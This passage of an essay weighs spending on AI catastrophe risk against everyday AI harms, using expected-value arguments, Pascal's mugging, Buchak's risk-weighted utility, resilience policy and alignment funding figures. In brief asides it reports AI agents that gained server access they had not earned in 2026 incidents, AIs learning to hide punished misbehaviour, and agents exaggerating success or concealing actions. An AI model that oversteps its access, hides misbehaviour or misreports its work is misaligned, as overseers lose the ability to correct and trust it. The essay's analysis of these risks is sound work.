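In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can set prices from the record of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record nor a precise model. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, similarly criticizes seemingly precise figures and recommends examining how a disaster could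 actually happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

Not knowing the probability doesn't justify treating it as zero, however. In the invented example, the catastrophe matters as much as the everyday errors if its yearly chance is 0.01%. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is zero, and gives a 10% chance to the original figure of 0.1%, should use an average of 0.01%. Research that could tell the two possibilities apart would also be valuable, because it has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that costs $1 billion a year.

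Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 90% is a guess too. They also point out that people don't know the effects of policies, including whether some would make a catastrophe more likely. That is a serious problem for the hypothetical project that cuts the risk by 1.5%. The owner could count everyday errors before and after a project, but nobody could measure a fall from 0.1% to 0.0985%.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

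Multiplying probability by severity gives strange results when severity has no limit. A project with one chance in a trillion of saving a quadrillion future lives saves 1,000 lives on average, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 900. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable.

Pascal's mugging is the best-known illustration. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, based on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying. But the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt, so an expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet.

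The ways of avoiding fanaticism also have problems. If we ignore every probability below one in a million, we will ignore a million independent dangers that each have a one in 2 million chance of happening, even though there is a 39% chance that at least one of them happens. If we instead cap how much value an outcome can have, saving another billion lives counts for almost nothing once the total is close to the cap. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, have defended fanaticism because the alternatives look worse.

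*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) links concern about AI catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely God's existence is. The comparison fits some versions of the concern much better than others. If 1,000 researchers together reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would reduce it by one in 100,000 on average, which in expectation would save 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. This calculation doesn't count future generations or rely on an absurdly small probability.

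If each researcher reduces the chance of human extinction by only one in 10 billion, each saves, on average, less than one of the people alive today. The work could then be worthwhile only because of the people who might live later, and the charge of fanaticism would be much stronger. So the dispute depends on how much the research reduces the risk.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Dung compares preparing for an AI catastrophe to insuring a house against fire. If a $400,000 house has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning down this year, the average loss is $200, but many owners would pay $300 for insurance. The usual explanation is that losing a whole home hurts more than 400,000 times as much as losing a dollar. Ordinary expected utility theory allows for this by giving large losses a disproportionately large disutility.

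Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), adjusts the probabilities too. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the rule is

value = worst outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², the person gives extra weight to the worst outcome. In the example, the yearly chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 0.999, and its square is 0.998001. The value of the gamble is then

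−$1 trillion + 0.998001 × $1 trillion = −$1.999 billion

The catastrophe now counts for almost twice its average cost, while the everyday errors still count for $100 million because they happen every year. The first catastrophe project is therefore worth about $30 million instead of $15 million, more than any of the everyday projects. But this doubling is small compared with the disagreement about the probability, which spans several orders of magnitude.

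Caution can also favour everyday work. Suppose a donor applies the same rule to the good her own money does. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people saves 10 on average, but the squared probability is 0.01%, so she values it at 0.1 lives and prefers a project that is certain to save one person. Her caution is about wasting her money, whereas in the first calculation the caution was about what happens to the world. A donor who cares more about the victims than about her own record has reason to use the first calculation.

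Buchak's rule also faces a theoretical objection because it violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same result in some situation, that situation should not affect the choice between them. Many decision theorists consider this principle a requirement of rationality, but Buchak rejects it.

### Harm to people alive today

The Nation argues that talk of uncontrollable AI distracts the public from AI that obeys its users. Its main example is Lavender, a system that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used early in the war in Gaza to list people to kill. If the system did what the army wanted, better alignment with its operator would not have saved anyone, though laws and political pressure might have. The example therefore supports the argument about public attention more than it supports any particular way of dividing alignment research.

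Other present harms do come from faulty AI, and we usually know who suffers them. The psychologist Paul Bloom warns in *Death by AI* that vivid cases get too much weight. He describes the front-page coverage of Kit Kat, a San Francisco cat killed by a robot taxi, and recommends comparing a technology's performance with that of the alternatives. Bloom was writing about whether people should use AI products, but his warning also applies to research budgets. It applies to extinction as well, since stories about killer machines are vivid too.

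A better reason to favour identifiable people is that someone who is certain to suffer a serious injury may have a stronger claim to help than any one of a million people who each face a one-in-a-million risk of it. But this doesn't always favour work on everyday harms. If Hubinger is right, everyone alive has more than a 10% chance of being killed by AI within a decade, which gives each person a strong claim. If the chance is instead only one in a million, the people harmed today have the stronger claim.

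### Testing methods on everyday failures

Improvements are also easier to detect when failures are common. Suppose a new training method halves an error rate. If the old rate was 1 in 100, about 4,700 trials of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If it was 1 in a million, each version needs about 47 million trials. Researchers can therefore find out in a week that a method is useless against everyday failures, but they may never find this out for the rarest ones.

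It is hard to know whether methods that reduce common failures also reduce dangerous ones. Dung notes that if developers punish the misbehaviour they detect, an AI may just learn to hide it better. A method could then reduce visible errors while making the worst outcome more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be shut down and redesigned if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

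The incidents of 2026 are hard to fit to this picture, because OpenAI's agents did not earn their access to Hugging Face's servers by doing well on easier jobs. In September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* conceded that the original essay had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But it also noted that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. Developers will have time to learn from small failures if these keep coming to light before serious ones happen.

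### Resilience

Instead of estimating probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from accidents and attacks. This includes early warning systems, reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for likely targets. They consider most of these policies "no regret" because they would be useful however AI develops.

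Suppose the invented catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and better defences would halve its damage. They would save an average of $500 million a year. Even if the chance turns out to be zero, they would still reduce the damage from criminals and power cuts. Alignment research has no comparable use outside AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders responded to internet worms with better browsers, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and closer screening of orders for synthetic biology materials. They think governments have neglected this work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas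 a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence and alignment only one part of a broad portfolio. This claim is about where more effort would help, so it can be true even if catastrophes account for most of the expected harm.

Resilience has a limit, since nobody can recover from extinction. It is also designed for temporary shocks. Dung points out that accidents are usually limited in time and space, while a misaligned AI that is more powerful than humanity could keep working against people permanently. Some of the proposed policies may even make that harder to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful models widely available to defenders, and they accept that this could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than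 people. They would go ahead cautiously and change course if the evidence changed.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to their reasoning more than to their policies. Its author accepts that AI may affect society gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The author still thinks strengthening defences may be right, because attackers will have this abnormal technology too.

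### How researchers and funders divide their effort

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Using a language model on the titles and abstracts, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. They also searched all the papers for keywords related to risky uses and behaviour. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

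| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects made up about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots, and only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. The companies' safety research mostly involved aligning and testing models, usually before release.

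Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect high-stakes uses, and they blame commercial incentives and an ideology focused on existential risk. Their counts of papers are better evidence of the neglect than of its causes. But the percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The search for medical papers looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The companies may also study their products without publishing the results.

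The figures also don't show that companies spend most of their effort on catastrophes, because Strauss and colleagues separate research on models before release from research on how people use them afterwards. Alignment before release includes everyday work such as training chatbots to be polite and accurate, and a medical error after release can kill. A count of papers by the severity of the harm they address would answer the question more directly.

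The aim of public funding for alignment is easier to identify. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Its backers include several governments and charities, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The institute's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants a choice of two challenges, both aimed at severe harm: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Many of the research questions suggested in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* concern ways for people to supervise AI that is hard to check.

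The UK AI Security Institute has also funded work closer to present uses of AI. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting areas such as healthcare, transport and financial markets. The grants total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's first round. This comparison covers only two programmes at one institute and leaves out what hospitals and banks spend on safety themselves.

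According to the UK government, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time" when the Alignment Project began. Kapoor and colleagues use similar language about resilience. Both fields could be short of money, but neither claim includes an estimate of what another £1 million would achieve.

### Work that reduces both kinds of harm

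Some projects reduce both everyday errors and the risk of catastrophe, so we don't always have to choose between them. Suppose a $10 million project would remove 10% of everyday errors and also cut the chance of the catastrophe by 1%. It is worse at each job than the specialised projects, but it saves $10 million on each. The total of $20 million is as much as the best specialised project saves and more than any of the others.

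Research on honest reporting is a good candidate for work that helps prevent both minor and severe harms. The same habit of exaggerating success wastes a programmer's afternoon and makes an AI's safety research untrustworthy. An agent that stops at a barrier, or asks before it goes beyond its instructions, is similarly useful in an office and in a power station. In the severe cases, the benefit depends on whether the agent keeps behaving well when it could gain more by behaving badly.

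Better supervision could help with both low-stakes training and preventing catastrophes because, as Christiano argued, both need someone who can judge what an AI proposes to do. The UK government also presents alignment as a way to remove a barrier to using AI, since people won't adopt systems they don't trust.

Other work mostly addresses either the worst outcomes or more ordinary harms. For example, research on copyright will do little to prevent extinction, and screening orders for dangerous biological materials won't make a chatbot's legal advice more accurate.

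Access to records of how people use AI would help researchers study both common and rare failures. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers samples of privacy-protected logs from high-risk uses, while accredited auditors see more and regulators can demand the rest. With the total number of actions, researchers could calculate error rates, which public incident reports can't provide. They could also search the logs for rarer behaviour, such as agents hiding what they have done.
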